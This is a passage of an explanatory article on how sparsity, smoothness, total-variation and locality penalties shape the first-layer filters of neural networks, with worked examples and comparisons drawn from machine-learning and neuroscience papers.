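# Spatial and sparsity penalties on the first layer of a neural network, and their effect on interpretability

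## What is a first-layer filter, and why does it often look like noise?

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers, each made of many simple units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by an adjustable weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, most often the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the network makes fewer errors on a set of examples. Only first-layer units receive the raw input, such as the brightness of pixels or the letters of a DNA sequence. Each of these units has one weight for every input it receives, so we can arrange its weights in the shape of the input and view them as a picture, called the unit's filter.

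Some first-layer filters show edges or pen strokes, but many look like television static, even in networks that classify well. Researchers who work on image classifiers, on models of biological neurons and on DNA have responded by adding penalties to the training loss. These are extra terms that grow when weights are scattered or jagged. Such a penalty might remove meaningless noise, or it might erase something the network had learned. To tell which, we need to know where the static comes from, and much of it has a simple origin.

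### Reading a filter

scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, a worked example from a popular programming library, trains a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so each of the 40 first-layer units has 784 weights, and the example folds those 784 numbers back into a 28 × 28 picture. Light squares mark positive weights, where brightness raises the unit's sum, and dark squares mark negative ones. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give the rule for reading such a picture: the unit responds most when the input looks like its weights. Strictly, that holds among inputs of equal overall size, measured by the sum of their squares.

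First-layer weights can be read more directly than those in any deeper layer. A first-layer weight of 0.3 on a pixel means that the unit's sum rises by 0.3 when that pixel's brightness rises by 1. A second-layer weight multiplies the output of a first-layer unit, so it means little until one knows what that unit responds to. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) makes this point for colour images, where first-layer weights attach directly to the red, green and blue channels. Later layers have far too many input channels to draw in three colours, and according to the paper, few people look at those weights at all.

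### Three ways to wire the first layer

The room a filter has for static depends on how many inputs the unit reads. Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, set out the alternatives for a one-dimensional input x. In a fully connected layer, unit i computes

z_i = Σ_j w_ij x_j

and the sum runs over every input j. A locally connected layer has the same formula, but w_ij is zero unless input j lies close to unit i, within half a patch width (|i − j| ≤ k/2). A convolutional layer also reuses one patch of weights at every position, so that w_ij depends only on the difference i − j. That reused patch is the kernel.

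On MNIST, a fully connected unit has 784 weights, while a 3 × 3 kernel has nine. Nine weights on adjacent pixels are local whatever their values, and they leave little room for a pattern to be smooth or jagged. Penalties on the layout of weights can therefore change the most in fully connected layers, followed by convolutional layers with large kernels. Batra's course slides, *CS 4803 / 7643*, show a well-known example of large kernels. The first layer of the image classifier AlexNet has 64 kernels of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, or 363 weights each.

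Convolution combines local wiring with reuse of the same weights across the image. Pogodin and colleagues trained the same 20-layer architecture with and without this reuse on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The convolutional version reached 88.3% accuracy and the locally connected version 80.9%. A penalty that draws fully connected filters into patches imitates local wiring but does not supply the weight reuse that added 7.4 percentage points in this experiment.

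### Why static survives training

Training has to start from random weights because units that start out identical receive identical updates and never diverge. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this with a network of four hidden units that must separate a ring of points from a disk. After 3,000 passes, the network's accuracy was 50.0% when its weights started at zero and 100.0% when they started at random values. Every filter therefore looks like noise before the first step, and how it looks after training depends on how much of that noise training removes.

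Training can leave some of the random starting noise in a first-layer filter untouched. The gradient for a first-layer weight, which sets the size and direction of each update, is the product of its pixel's value and an error signal from the layers above. If a pixel is zero in every training image, as in the black corners of MNIST, the gradient is always zero and the weight never changes. The noise remains even if the images are rescaled so that black is no longer zero. *Sign Lock-In* (2026), which examines how weights keep their starting signs, trains on MNIST after the usual rescaling and subtraction of the mean brightness, which turn black into about −0.42. The weights on the corner pixels then move, but under plain gradient descent those in the same filter all move by the same amount, so the random differences between them remain.

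A whole unit can also stop learning, because a ReLU unit whose sum is negative for every image passes no error signal to its weights. *DeepTracker* (2018), a tool for monitoring network training, found two filters among the 64 in a convolutional first layer that never changed during training. Setting both to zero did not affect performance, whereas zeroing other filters chosen at random would have caused a few thousand more images to be mislabelled.

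Most pixels do vary, and there the static fades at a speed that depends on the data. Linear regression, the simplest case, allows an exact calculation. Consider a pattern of weights across the pixels, such as "all equal" or "alternating plus and minus", and let v be the variance of the training images along that pattern. For the images' principal components, which are patterns whose strengths are uncorrelated with one another, *Why Momentum Really Works* derives a closed formula for gradient descent. The gap between the current weight along the pattern and its best value gets multiplied at every step by

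1 − rate × v

where the rate is the size of the training step. With a rate of 0.1, the share of the starting error that remains is as follows.

| Variance v along the pattern | Left after 1,000 steps | Left after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Fine-grained patterns fall in the low rows of this table because neighbouring pixels in an image tend to be about equally bright. If two neighbours each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.999, the pattern that adds them has variance 1.999, and the pattern that subtracts one from the other has variance 0.001. Suppose their weights start at 0.03 and −0.02, and the best value for both is 0.5. After 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.1, the average of the two weights has reached 0.5 almost exactly, but the difference between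 them has shrunk only from 0.05 to 0.045. The weights end at about 0.523 and 0.477. Over hundreds of pixels, the same process leaves a broad learned shape with the fine-grained pattern of the starting weights still on top of it.

The same mechanism operates in at least one kind of network with a hidden layer, the two-layer linear network. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics and Generalization* (2026) gives training equations for this network in which the input covariance multiplies the first-layer weights, so a pattern with little variance again receives little correction. In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, Advani and Saxe (2017) call the directions with no variance at all a "frozen subspace". Constant pixels can cause this, and so can a shortage of data. For example, 500 images of 784 pixels leave at least 284 independent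 patterns along which the training set does not vary.

In *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015) trained a nonlinear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on MNIST and plotted its 256 first-layer filters. The filters looked like noise when the starting weights were the usual size, but showed faint outlines of digits when the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.001, about 36 times smaller. This was judged by eye on one small network, but it is what we would expect if the noise is left over from the starting weights. Consistent with this, most weights in the small MNIST classifier in *Sign Lock-In* kept their random initial sign through 2,000 training steps.

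Tiny starting weights are not a general remedy. *Introduction to Computer Vision* explains that starting weights of the usual size keep the signal from fading across many layers. With a fixed standard deviation of 0.05, the signal had almost vanished after 20 layers.

A layer whose filters look noisy may still have learned something useful. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) took trained, fully connected networks and reset one layer at a time to its random starting weights. The networks tolerated this in later layers but were very sensitive to it in the first, so the first layer had learned something that the rest depended on. The noise in its filters may do little harm. An error of size e along a pattern of variance v adds e² × v to the variance of the unit's sum, so an error at v = 0.001 has a thousandth of the effect of the same error at v = 1, although the two look equally strong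 in a picture of the filter. The scikit-learn network classified 95.3% of its test images correctly after only eight passes through the data, when, according to its documentation, the filters were still much rougher than they would be after longer training.

Longer training helps only up to a point, because filters can also pick up noise when the network fits random errors in the training labels. Advani and Saxe show that the damage from fitting these errors grows with time towards a limit proportional to 1/v. The patterns with the smallest v, which lose their starting noise most slowly, therefore end up with the most fitted noise. A filter can look rough because training stopped early or because it ran too long on too few examples, and it is impossible to tell which from the picture alone.

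### What weight decay changes

A penalty enters training as an addition to the loss, the number that measures the network's errors and that training tries to lower:

total loss = training loss + λ × penalty

The penalty strength λ sets the exchange rate between the two terms. Researchers usually choose it by trying several values and comparing accuracy on examples held out from training. The ordinary default is weight decay, or the L2 penalty, which charges for the sum of the squared weights. Dive into Deep Learning, an online textbook, suggests that it may be the most widely used technique of its type. With the customary factor of one half in front of the sum, each training step becomes

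new weight = (1 − rate × λ) × old weight − rate × gradient of the training loss

so every weight shrinks slightly at every step, whatever the data do. A weight on an always-black pixel now has somewhere to go. With a rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.01 it falls to 37% of its starting value in 1,000 steps and to 0.005% in 10,000. Stalled units shrink too, as *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?* (2024) points out for units that no feature or noise in the data activates: the loss has no gradient there, and weight decay alone moves the weights.

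Where pixels vary, weight decay works on the same fine-grained patterns that training neglects. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* illustrates this with two thermometers side by side, whose readings are nearly equal, much like neighbouring pixels. A model may weight them (1, 1) or (501, −499). Both pairs sum to 2 and give similar predictions as long as the readings agree, but the second pair turns a tiny discrepancy into a large error. Its squared weights add up to 500,002, against 2 for the first, so even a weak penalty favours the average. In general, linear regression with weight decay ends with each principal component at

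v / (v + λ)

times the value it would have had without the penalty. With λ = 0.01, a pattern of variance 1 keeps 99% of that value and a pattern of variance 0.001 keeps 9%. The second figure applies to useful detail as much as to noise. If the correct answer does depend on a slight difference between two neighbouring pixels, weight decay suppresses that difference too.

The effect of weight decay depends on its strength and on training time. In the earlier example, where 90% of the starting error survived at v = 0.001, λ = 0.01 reduces the surviving share of the random starting weight to 33% after 1,000 steps. With λ = 0.0001, the share is still about 90%. A network trained briefly with mild weight decay can therefore have filters about as noisy as one trained without it. At the other extreme, *The Art of Regularization*, a blog post, applies a deliberately excessive L2 penalty to a one-layer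 MNIST classifier. The weights, which had ranged from −1.95 to 1.64, ended between −0.062 and 0.094, and accuracy fell from 93.2% to 76.0%. These figures give little indication of how much accuracy a well-chosen λ would sacrifice.

### Sparse, localised, connected, smooth

Weight decay does not depend on where a weight sits, since shuffling the 784 weights of a filter leaves the sum of their squares unchanged. If weight decay makes a filter smoother, it does so through the correlations between pixels in the data. Anyone who wants a particular layout has to specify it, and people who call a filter "clean" may mean any of four properties. A filter is sparse if few of its weights are nonzero, localised if those weights all lie in one region, connected if they form one unbroken patch, and smooth if the values change gradually from each pixel to the next. In the grids below, a dot is a zero, and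 two weights touch only if their cells share a side.

```
     A                B                C

9 . . . . .      . . . . . .      9 7 . . . .
. . . . 7 .      . 9 . 7 . .      . 8 . . . .
. . . . . .      . . 8 . . .      . 9 7 8 . .
. 8 . . . .      . 7 . 9 . .      . . . 9 . .
. . . . . 9      . . . . . .      . . . 7 8 9
. . 7 . . .      . . . . . .      . . . . . 8


     D                E

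1 2 3 4 5 6      . . . . . .
2 3 4 5 6 7      . 1 2 1 . .
3 4 5 6 7 8      . 2 4 2 . .
4 5 6 7 8 9      . 1 2 1 . .
5 6 7 8 9 9      . . . . . .
6 7 8 9 9 9      . . . . . .
```

| Filter | Non-zero weights (of 36) | Sparse | Localised | Connected | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | yes | no | no | no |
| B | 5 | yes | yes | no | no |
| C | 11 | yes | no | yes | no |
| D | 36 | no | no | yes | yes |
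| E | 9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Real filters also have negative weights, and their small values are rarely exactly zero, so in practice each "yes" depends on a threshold. The grids still show that a filter can have some of these properties without the others. C is one unbroken line, but it winds from corner to corner. D has no abrupt steps, but it covers the whole image. A and B contain the same five numbers (two 9s, an 8 and two 7s), so any penalty that treats each weight separately, whether by its square or its absolute value, is the same for both. Only a penalty that depends on position can favour B.

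## How does each penalty change the weights?

At every training step, the training loss and the penalty both pull on each weight. The size of the penalty's pull is its gradient multiplied by the penalty strength λ and the learning rate. Under weight decay, this pull is proportional to the weight, so it shrinks large weights much faster than small ones. Other penalties pull every weight equally hard, act on whole groups of weights, or pull a weight towards its neighbours or towards a centre. These differences determine whether filters become sparse, localised, connected or smooth.

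### L1 pulls equally on every weight

The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, Σ |w_i|. Its gradient is +1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one, regardless of the weight's size. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.01, L1 shrinks a weight of 1 and a weight of 0.01 by the same 0.001 per step. Weight decay at the same settings shrinks the first by 0.001 and the second by 0.00001. If the training loss has no gradient for a weight of 0.05, L1 brings that weight to zero in 50 steps, while weight decay leaves about 95% of it after the same number of steps.

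Many programs take the step for the training loss first and then apply L1 separately, by soft thresholding. With t = rate × λ, the rule is

new weight = 0 if |w| ≤ t, otherwise w moved t closer to zero

With t = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4, a weight of −0.3 becomes −0.2, and a weight of 0.05 becomes exactly 0. *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering* (Shah, Brackbill and colleagues, 2020) uses this operator to fit models of retinal neurons.

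In linear regression with uncorrelated pixels, L1 has a stronger effect on the weights of pixels that vary less. If a pixel has variance v, L1 moves its weight λ / v closer to zero than it would be without the penalty, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.01, the weight of a pixel with variance 1 shrinks by 0.01. The weight of a pixel with variance 0.01, which might be near the dark border of a digit image, shrinks by up to 1, which is enough to set most weights to zero.

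L1 behaves less predictably on real images, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. For the two thermometers with nearly equal readings, the weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) give similar predictions, and the L1 penalty is 2 for all three. Weight decay favours the even split because its squares sum to 2, while those of the other two sum to 4. Under L1, small chance differences in the data decide which thermometer keeps its weight. L1 can likewise leave some pixels in an image filter with large weights and their near-identical neighbours with none, so the filter can become sparse but look more speckled.

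L1 also doesn't depend on where the pixels are, as Shah and colleagues point out. Suppose we scramble the pixels of every training image in the same way, and scramble the starting weights to match. A fully connected network trained with L1 then goes through the same steps as before and ends with the same filters, scrambled. Any localisation that appears under L1 must therefore come from the correlations in the images.

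### Switching groups of weights on and off

L1 removes weights one at a time. A group-sparsity penalty removes them in blocks that the researcher chooses beforehand, so that all the weights in a block stay or go together. *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011) describes this as arguably the most natural form of structured sparsity. Jenatton, Audibert and Bach (2009), in *Structured Variable Selection with Sparsity-Inducing Norms*, give a general formula:

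penalty = Σ over groups G of √( Σ over j in G of w_j² )

The group penalty adds up the lengths of the groups, where a group's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If every weight forms its own group, the result is L1. Without the square root, the sum over groups that don't overlap would be ordinary weight decay. The penalty can also include a multiplier for each weight within each group, which is left out here.

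The gradient for one weight is the weight divided by the length of its group. The pull on the whole group therefore has a constant size, and the weights in the group share it in proportion. The thresholding step multiplies the group by

1 − t / length

or sets it to zero if its length is t or less. A group with weights 0.3 and 0.4 has length 0.5. With t = 0.1 it becomes 0.24 and 0.32, and with t = 0.6 both weights vanish at once. Soft thresholding each weight with t = 0.35 would have removed 0.3 and kept 0.05 of the other.

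The effect of a group penalty on a filter depends on how the weights are grouped. One option is to group all the weights that leave a given pixel. A fully connected layer with 40 units on MNIST then has 784 groups of 40 weights. When the penalty removes a group, no unit receives input from that pixel. This is a good way to find which pixels the network can do without, but it cannot give each filter its own region, because all 40 filters lose the same pixels.

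The penalty can also group weights by input channel, such as the red values of all pixels. AlexNet's first layer would have three groups, each with 64 × 11 × 11 = 7,744 weights, and zeroing one would remove that colour from the network's input. A finer version groups the 121 weights that one kernel has for one colour, so one kernel can drop red and another blue. Neither version affects the spatial layout, because all the positions in a group are kept or removed together.

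To control the layout, Jenatton and colleagues let the groups overlap. In a row of eight weights, they would penalise every run that starts at the left end (the first weight, the first two, and so on up to seven) and every run of one to seven weights that ends at the right. Removing any of these 14 groups removes weights from one end, so the remaining weights form one unbroken stretch. Of the 256 ways to switch eight weights on or off, this leaves only the 36 unbroken stretches and the empty filter.

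On an image, the groups are half-planes: the top k rows, the bottom k rows, the leftmost k columns and the rightmost k columns. Setting some of these groups to zero leaves a rectangle of weights. For a 28 × 28 filter, 108 groups allow 164,836 different rectangles, and adding diagonal half-planes allows shapes with up to eight sides. The penalty confines a filter to a region but does little to set individual pixels inside it to zero. In checkerboard filter B of the 6 × 6 grids, for example, the gaps in the 3 × 3 block could still become nonzero.

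Jenatton and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that sparse solutions have these shapes with probability one. Their proof covers linear models that predict a continuous quantity and are trained with a convex loss, and they note that it does not apply directly to classification. It also does not cover neural networks, whose loss is not convex, so in a network the penalty encourages rectangles but does not guarantee them.

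In *Structured Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, Jenatton, Obozinski and Bach (2009) learned 36 patterns whose weighted sums approximate photographs of faces reduced to 38 × 27 pixels. With the half-plane penalty in the form given above, the patterns were not sparse enough. That penalty adds up group lengths, so it is the same for two groups of length 1 as for one group of length 2 and an empty one. They instead added the square roots of the lengths and squared the total, which gives 4 in the first case and 2 in the second.

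With this change, the patterns covered compact areas such as the mouth and the eyes. Non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method that forbids negative numbers, gave patterns that were sparse but not confined to one area. The compact patterns also worked better for recognising people who wore sunglasses or scarves, a task on which a method with sparsity alone performed poorly. These patterns come from a linear decomposition of images, so the result is evidence that the penalty affects layout, but it doesn't establish how the penalty would affect a classifier's filters.

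The algorithm behind this experiment replaces the group penalty with weight decay of a different strength for each weight, and updates the strengths after every round. In the simpler version that adds plain lengths, the strength for a weight is the sum of 1 / length over all groups that contain it. A stray weight of 0.1 at the left end of a row is a group of its own, which adds 1 / 0.1 = 10 to its decay strength. Weights in nearly empty border regions therefore decay fastest.

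### Smoothness pulls a weight towards its neighbours

A smoothness penalty depends on the differences between adjacent weights:

penalty = Σ over neighbouring pairs of (w_i − w_j)²

The gradient of the smoothness penalty for w_i is twice the sum of its differences from its neighbours, so each step moves every weight towards the average of those around it. For example, if a row of weights is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and the learning rate × λ is 0.1, one step of the penalty alone produces 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0. The total is still 1, but two of the zeros have become non-zero, whereas L1 would have lowered the spike and left the zeros alone. Many such steps gradually blur the weights.

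Some researchers penalise the squared Laplacian instead, which measures how far each weight departs from a weighted average of those around it. Goldin, Lefebvre and colleagues (2022), in *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina*, compute it by sliding this small grid across the filter:

```
        1    2    1
1/4 ×   2  −12    2
        1    2    1
```

The nine numbers in the Laplacian kernel add up to zero, so a flat area produces no penalty. A steady slope produces none either, because the higher weights on one side balance the lower ones on the other. The Laplacian penalty therefore allows gradual slopes across a filter and acts mainly on bends and spikes. The penalty on squared differences does penalise slopes.

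Both versions suppress fine patterns much more than broad ones. For a wave that repeats every N pixels along a long row of weights, with squared weights that add up to 1, the squared-difference penalty is 4 sin²(π/N). The squared-Laplacian penalty, in its simplest one-dimensional form, is the square of that. In linear regression, a wave with penalty c keeps v / (v + λc) of its unpenalised strength, where v is the variance of the data along the wave. The table uses v = 1 and λ = 1.

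| Wave repeats every | Squared differences | Share kept | Squared Laplacian | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 4 | 20% | 16 | 6% |
| 4 pixels | 2 | 33% | 4 | 20% |
| 8 pixels | 0.59 | 63% | 0.34 | 74% |
| 16 pixels | 0.15 | 87% | 0.02 | 98% |
| never (flat) | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Under weight decay, c would be 1 and the share 50% in every row. In photographs the fine waves also have little variance, which widens the gap between them and the coarse waves. At v = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, weight decay left 9% of a pattern, while the penalty on squared differences leaves about 2% of an alternating one. Like weight decay, it shrinks useful fine detail along with the noise, so a filter that needs to respond to a thin line loses part of that response.

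There is also a statistical reading of smoothness, which starts from the idea of a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that one considers plausible before seeing any data. Feinman and Lake (2019), in *Learning a smooth kernel regularizer for convolutional neural networks*, explain that weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior in which every weight is independent of the others. Its strength is λ = 1/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation one expects of the weights. If one expects neighbouring weights to be correlated, the sum of squares gives way to

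θᵀ Σ⁻¹ θ

where θ is the list of weights and Σ is the table of their expected variances and covariances.

Suppose two weights each have variance 1 and an expected correlation of 0.9. The penalty is then about 1.05 for the pair (1, 1) and 20 for the pair (1, −1), while an independent prior gives 2 for both. A penalty on squared differences is an extreme case of the same formula. It gives equal weights no penalty, so the prior doesn't constrain the filter's overall level unless one adds weight decay.

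Feinman and Lake estimated Σ from trained networks instead of assuming it. They trained a small convolutional network 20 times on coloured silhouettes, collected the 5 × 5 first-layer kernels, and fitted a Gaussian to the 75 weights in each kernel. On kernels held out from the fit, the correlated Gaussian reached an average log-likelihood of 358.5, compared with 144.4 for the independent one. The trained kernels in this network therefore had the kind of correlation that a smoothness penalty assumes. An estimated Σ can also represent relationships that squared differences cannot, such as a positive centre that tends to occur with a negative surround.

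### Total variation allows sharp edges

The total-variation penalty replaces the squared differences by absolute ones:

penalty = Σ over neighbouring pairs of |w_i − w_j|

The total variation penalty uses the absolute differences between neighbouring weights where the smoothness penalty uses their squares, just as L1 uses absolute values where weight decay uses squares. Each neighbour therefore pulls on a weight with constant force, however large or small the difference, and neighbours that come close enough become exactly equal. For example, a thresholding step of size t = 0.1 changes adjacent weights of 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.5, while a step of t = 0.2 makes both 0.55. In a longer row or a grid, every weight takes part in several differences, so this simple rule no longer applies and programs compute the step with a short iterative calculation.

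Total variation uses the absolute differences between neighbouring weights, while a smoothness penalty uses the squared differences, so they affect edges very differently. Suppose the weights rise from 0 to 1, either in one jump or in four equal steps of 0.25. The total variation is 1 in both cases, but the squared differences add up to 1 for the jump and 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 for the gradual rise. A smoothness penalty therefore blurs a sharp boundary into a ramp, whereas total variation penalizes both equally. Strong total variation penalties tend to produce filters with flat patches and abrupt borders, which suits a filter that should detect a uniform blob better than one that should fade gradually.

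### Penalising distance

A locality penalty, unlike the penalties on differences, depends on how far apart two non-zero weights are. The simplest version fixes a centre for each filter and adds up d_i² × w_i², where d_i is the distance of pixel i from that centre. This is weight decay whose strength grows with the square of the distance, so a weight ten pixels out decays a hundred times as fast as a weight one pixel out. The same sum can penalise long connections if every unit has a position in space. However, someone has to choose the centres, and if all filters are centred on the middle of the image, the network makes little use of the edges.

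A filter can also supply its own centre. Let p_i be the share of weight i in the filter's summed squares, so that the p_i add up to 1. The centre is the average position μ = Σ p_i × i, and the penalty is the variance of position:

V = Σ p_i (i − μ)²

It equals half the average squared distance between two positions drawn at random with probabilities p. Its gradient for a weight is

2 w_i × ((i − μ)² − V) / Σ w_j²

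so the penalty shrinks weights that lie more than one standard deviation from the centre and enlarges those that lie nearer. If a filter has two separate patches, the centre lies closer to the heavier one. The lighter patch then shrinks, the centre moves further away from it, and the process speeds up. Unless the data keep the lighter patch alive, one region takes over.

Shah and colleagues wanted compact filters without choosing a centre, and introduced the locally normalised L1 penalty for their models of retinal neurons:

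penalty = Σ over i of |w_i| / (0.01 + sum of the absolute weights of i's neighbours)

The penalty on a weight is smaller when its neighbours are larger. The thresholding step holds the neighbours fixed and multiplies each pixel's threshold by 1 / (0.01 + neighbours). This factor is about 0.5 for a weight between two neighbours of size 1, and 100 for a weight with no neighbours. With a basic threshold of 0.005, the isolated weight becomes zero if it is smaller than 0.5, while the weight between the two neighbours shrinks by about 0.0025.

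### Eight weights under five penalties

The table compares the penalties on four filters with eight weights each. The squared weights in each filter add up to 4, so weight decay penalizes all four equally. The column for overlapping groups uses the 14 runs of weights that start at either end of the row, and total variation counts only differences between neighboring weights within the row.

| Filter | Weights | L1 | Overlapping groups | Total variation | Variance of position | Locally normalised L1 |
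|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 4 | 16.3 | 2 | 1.25 | 2.98 |
| B | 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 | 4 | 19.4 | 6 | 7.25 | 400 |
| C | 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 4 | 19.6 | 2 | 9.25 | 3.96 |
| D | 0.707 everywhere | 5.66 | 19.1 | 0 | 5.25 | 4.95 |

L1 separates the sparse filters from D but gives A, B and C the same score, since they contain the same numbers in a different order. Total variation gives B a higher score than A because B is broken up, but it gives A and C the same score of 2, and D a lower one. C scores as low as A partly because its patches touch the ends of the row, where they have no outer edge. If the patches were shifted inwards, to 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0, C would score 4, however wide the gap between them.

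In an image, the total variation of a flat patch of height 1 is the length of its outline. Two separate 2 × 2 squares have outlines totaling 16 pixel edges, while a single line of eight pixels has an outline of 18. Two distant patches can therefore have a lower total variation than one connected shape with the same number of pixels.

The locally normalised penalty is at least 80 times as high for B as for any other filter, because each of B's four weights is isolated. For flat patches of two or more weights, the penalty is roughly half a point per non-zero weight plus one point per patch. C's penalty is one point higher than A's because C has an extra patch, and the width of the gap again makes no difference. Only the variance of position and the overlapping groups penalties depend on that width. Unlike L1, both penalise D less than B and C, although D is the least sparse of the four filters.

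### Why researchers combine penalties

A low penalty alone does not make a filter good. If all the weight in A moved to one pixel with the value 2, the sum of squares would still be 4, but L1 would fall to 2 and the variance of position to 0. Total variation is lowest for a filter with no pattern. The training loss has to keep the penalties from pushing filters to these extremes, and penalties that push in opposite directions can also balance each other.

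L1 and total variation are a natural pair, because L1 removes weights and total variation joins them up. Statisticians call the combination the fused lasso. Adding the two columns of the table gives 6 for A and C, 10 for B and 5.66 for D, so the featureless filter, D, still has the lowest penalty. Counting L1 twice gives 10 for A and C, 14 for B and 11.3 for D, so A and C now have lower penalties than D, but B still does not. A and C remain tied at any ratio of the two strengths. If the aim is to have the weights connected in one place, a term that depends on distance has to break the tie.

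Each added penalty has its own strength to choose. McFarland, Cui and Butts (2013), in *Inferring Nonlinear Neuronal Computation Based on Physiologically Plausible Inputs*, combined a sparseness penalty with a squared-Laplacian smoothness penalty in a model of a neuron in a cat's visual cortex, with 3,200 weights per filter. They first set the sparseness strength to zero and varied the smoothness strength, then fixed smoothness and varied sparseness. They acknowledge that such a search does not generally find the best pair. Goldin and colleagues drew pairs of strengths at random and kept the pair with the lowest loss on held-out images, separately for each neuron. With both methods, a filter's appearance depends on the search as well as the data, and the strengths that predict best may not produce the tidiest filters.

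### Small weights that never reach zero

With an L1 penalty, the best solution has weights that are exactly zero, but ordinary gradient descent rarely reaches it. If a weight is at 0.0004 and the L1 pull is 0.001 per step, the next step takes it to −0.0006, the one after that takes it back to 0.0004, and it keeps jumping across zero until training stops. Most programs estimate the training loss from a few examples at a time, and the random variation in those estimates adds more jitter. Such weights are negligible in size, but a count of non-zero weights includes them, and a filter with one real patch can appear to cover the whole image.

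Soft thresholding solves this by setting a weight to zero whenever a step would have carried it past zero. The group version does the same for whole blocks of weights, as long as the blocks do not overlap. For overlapping groups and total variation, the exact step takes more computation. Many researchers add the penalty to the loss and use a standard optimiser. Goldin and colleagues did this with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, as did Klindt, Ecker and colleagues (2017) in *Neural system identification for large populations separating "what" and "where"*. The "sparse" weights in such a model are probably small, with few exact zeros.

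A simple remedy is to set all weights with magnitudes below a cutoff to zero after training and check that accuracy holds. The cutoff should be a fraction of the largest weight magnitude in the same filter, because the overall size of a filter's weights can be almost arbitrary. A fixed cutoff of 0.01 would erase much of a filter whose weights are small overall.

### Shrinking a filter without changing it

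The overall size of a filter's weights is arbitrary because the next layer can compensate for it. If the input to a ReLU unit becomes ten times smaller, so does its output. Dividing a unit's filter and constant offset by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 therefore leaves the network's predictions unchanged. The picture of the filter keeps its shape but looks fainter. However, the filter's L1 penalty and total variation fall to a tenth of their previous values, and its squared differences fall to a hundredth.

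If the penalty applies only to the first layer, dividing a filter's weights by 100 or 1,000 and scaling up the next layer's weights to compensate lowers the penalty without raising the training loss. In principle, the penalty can therefore approach zero while the filter stays just as noisy. In practice, training stops long before that. An L1 step also takes the small weights in a filter to zero before the large ones, so the filter's shape may well change along the way. How much it changes depends on the length of training and the step size as much as on λ, so the same λ can have quite different effects in two networks.

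Batch normalisation makes it even easier to lower the penalty by shrinking the filter. It subtracts the average of a unit's sum over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation, so any overall factor in the filter cancels out without a change in the next layer. Shrinking the filter also changes the speed of training, which a penalty on layout is not intended to do. When the filter shrinks tenfold, the gradient of the training loss with respect to its weights grows tenfold, so each step changes the filter a hundred times as much relative to its size.

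One remedy is to fix the next layer. McFarland and colleagues note that rescaling yields equivalent models, and restrict the weights that follow their filters to +1 or −1. With a fixed ReLU in between, shrinking a filter then shrinks its output and reduces accuracy. This restriction suits small models of single neurons, but it would remove much of what a large classifier learns in its second layer.

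Penalising both layers is less restrictive. Suppose a unit's filter has an L1 penalty of 4 and its single outgoing weight is 1, so the total L1 penalty is 5. Halving the filter and doubling the outgoing weight lowers the total to 2 + 2 = 4, but dividing the original filter by 10 and multiplying the outgoing weight by 10 raises it to 0.4 + 10 = 10.4. Rescaling can't bring the total below 4, so once training has reached that point, only a change in the filter's shape or in the unit's contribution to the output can lower the penalty further. The output layer of Klindt and colleagues' model has a similar balance, because it multiplies a map of locations by a list of feature weights and both have an L1 penalty. They also use batch normalisation to keep the output of the preceding layer at a fixed variance, which they call important for the penalty. Without it, that output could grow and let the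 penalised weights shrink.

A third approach is to make the penalty independent of the weights' overall size, either by rescaling each filter so that its squared weights add up to 1 before computing the penalty, or by dividing a squared penalty by the sum of the filter's squared weights. The variance of position already has this property. The locally normalised L1 penalty has it only partly. Halving all the weights lowers the penalty of filter A from 2.98 to 2.95 but that of filter B from 400 to 200, because the constant 0.01 dominates when a weight has no neighbours.

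The penalty has to be divided by the summed squares of each kernel separately. Goldin and colleagues use batch normalisation after their first layer and divide the Laplacian penalty by summed squares, but they pool both sums over all four kernels. If the Laplacian values are squared, shrinking all four kernels by the same factor leaves the pooled ratio unchanged, but shrinking only a rough kernel still lowers it. For example, if two kernels each have squares that add up to 1, and squared-Laplacian penalties of 0.1 and 4, the pooled ratio is 4.1 / 2 = 2.05. Dividing the rough kernel's weights by 10 lowers the ratio to 0.14 / 1.01, or about 0.14, and batch normalisation restores the kernel's output to its former size. Separate ratios would have stayed at 0.1 and 4.

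## Do localised filters appear without a spatial penalty?

Filters can become localised even when training makes no explicit use of pixel positions. A researcher who adds a spatial penalty and gets compact filters therefore needs to compare them with those the same network produces under plain L1, after pruning, or with no intervention.

### Sparse activity instead of sparse weights

The best-known early example comes from neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) trained a model on natural images, and it learned patterns that were localised, oriented like edges and tuned to a limited range of detail. The receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process visual signals, have the same properties.

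Their method, sparse coding, rebuilds each small patch of an image as a weighted sum of learned patterns. Huml, Tasissa and Ba (2023), in *Sparse, Geometric Autoencoder Models of V1*, give a common form of the loss, which for one patch is

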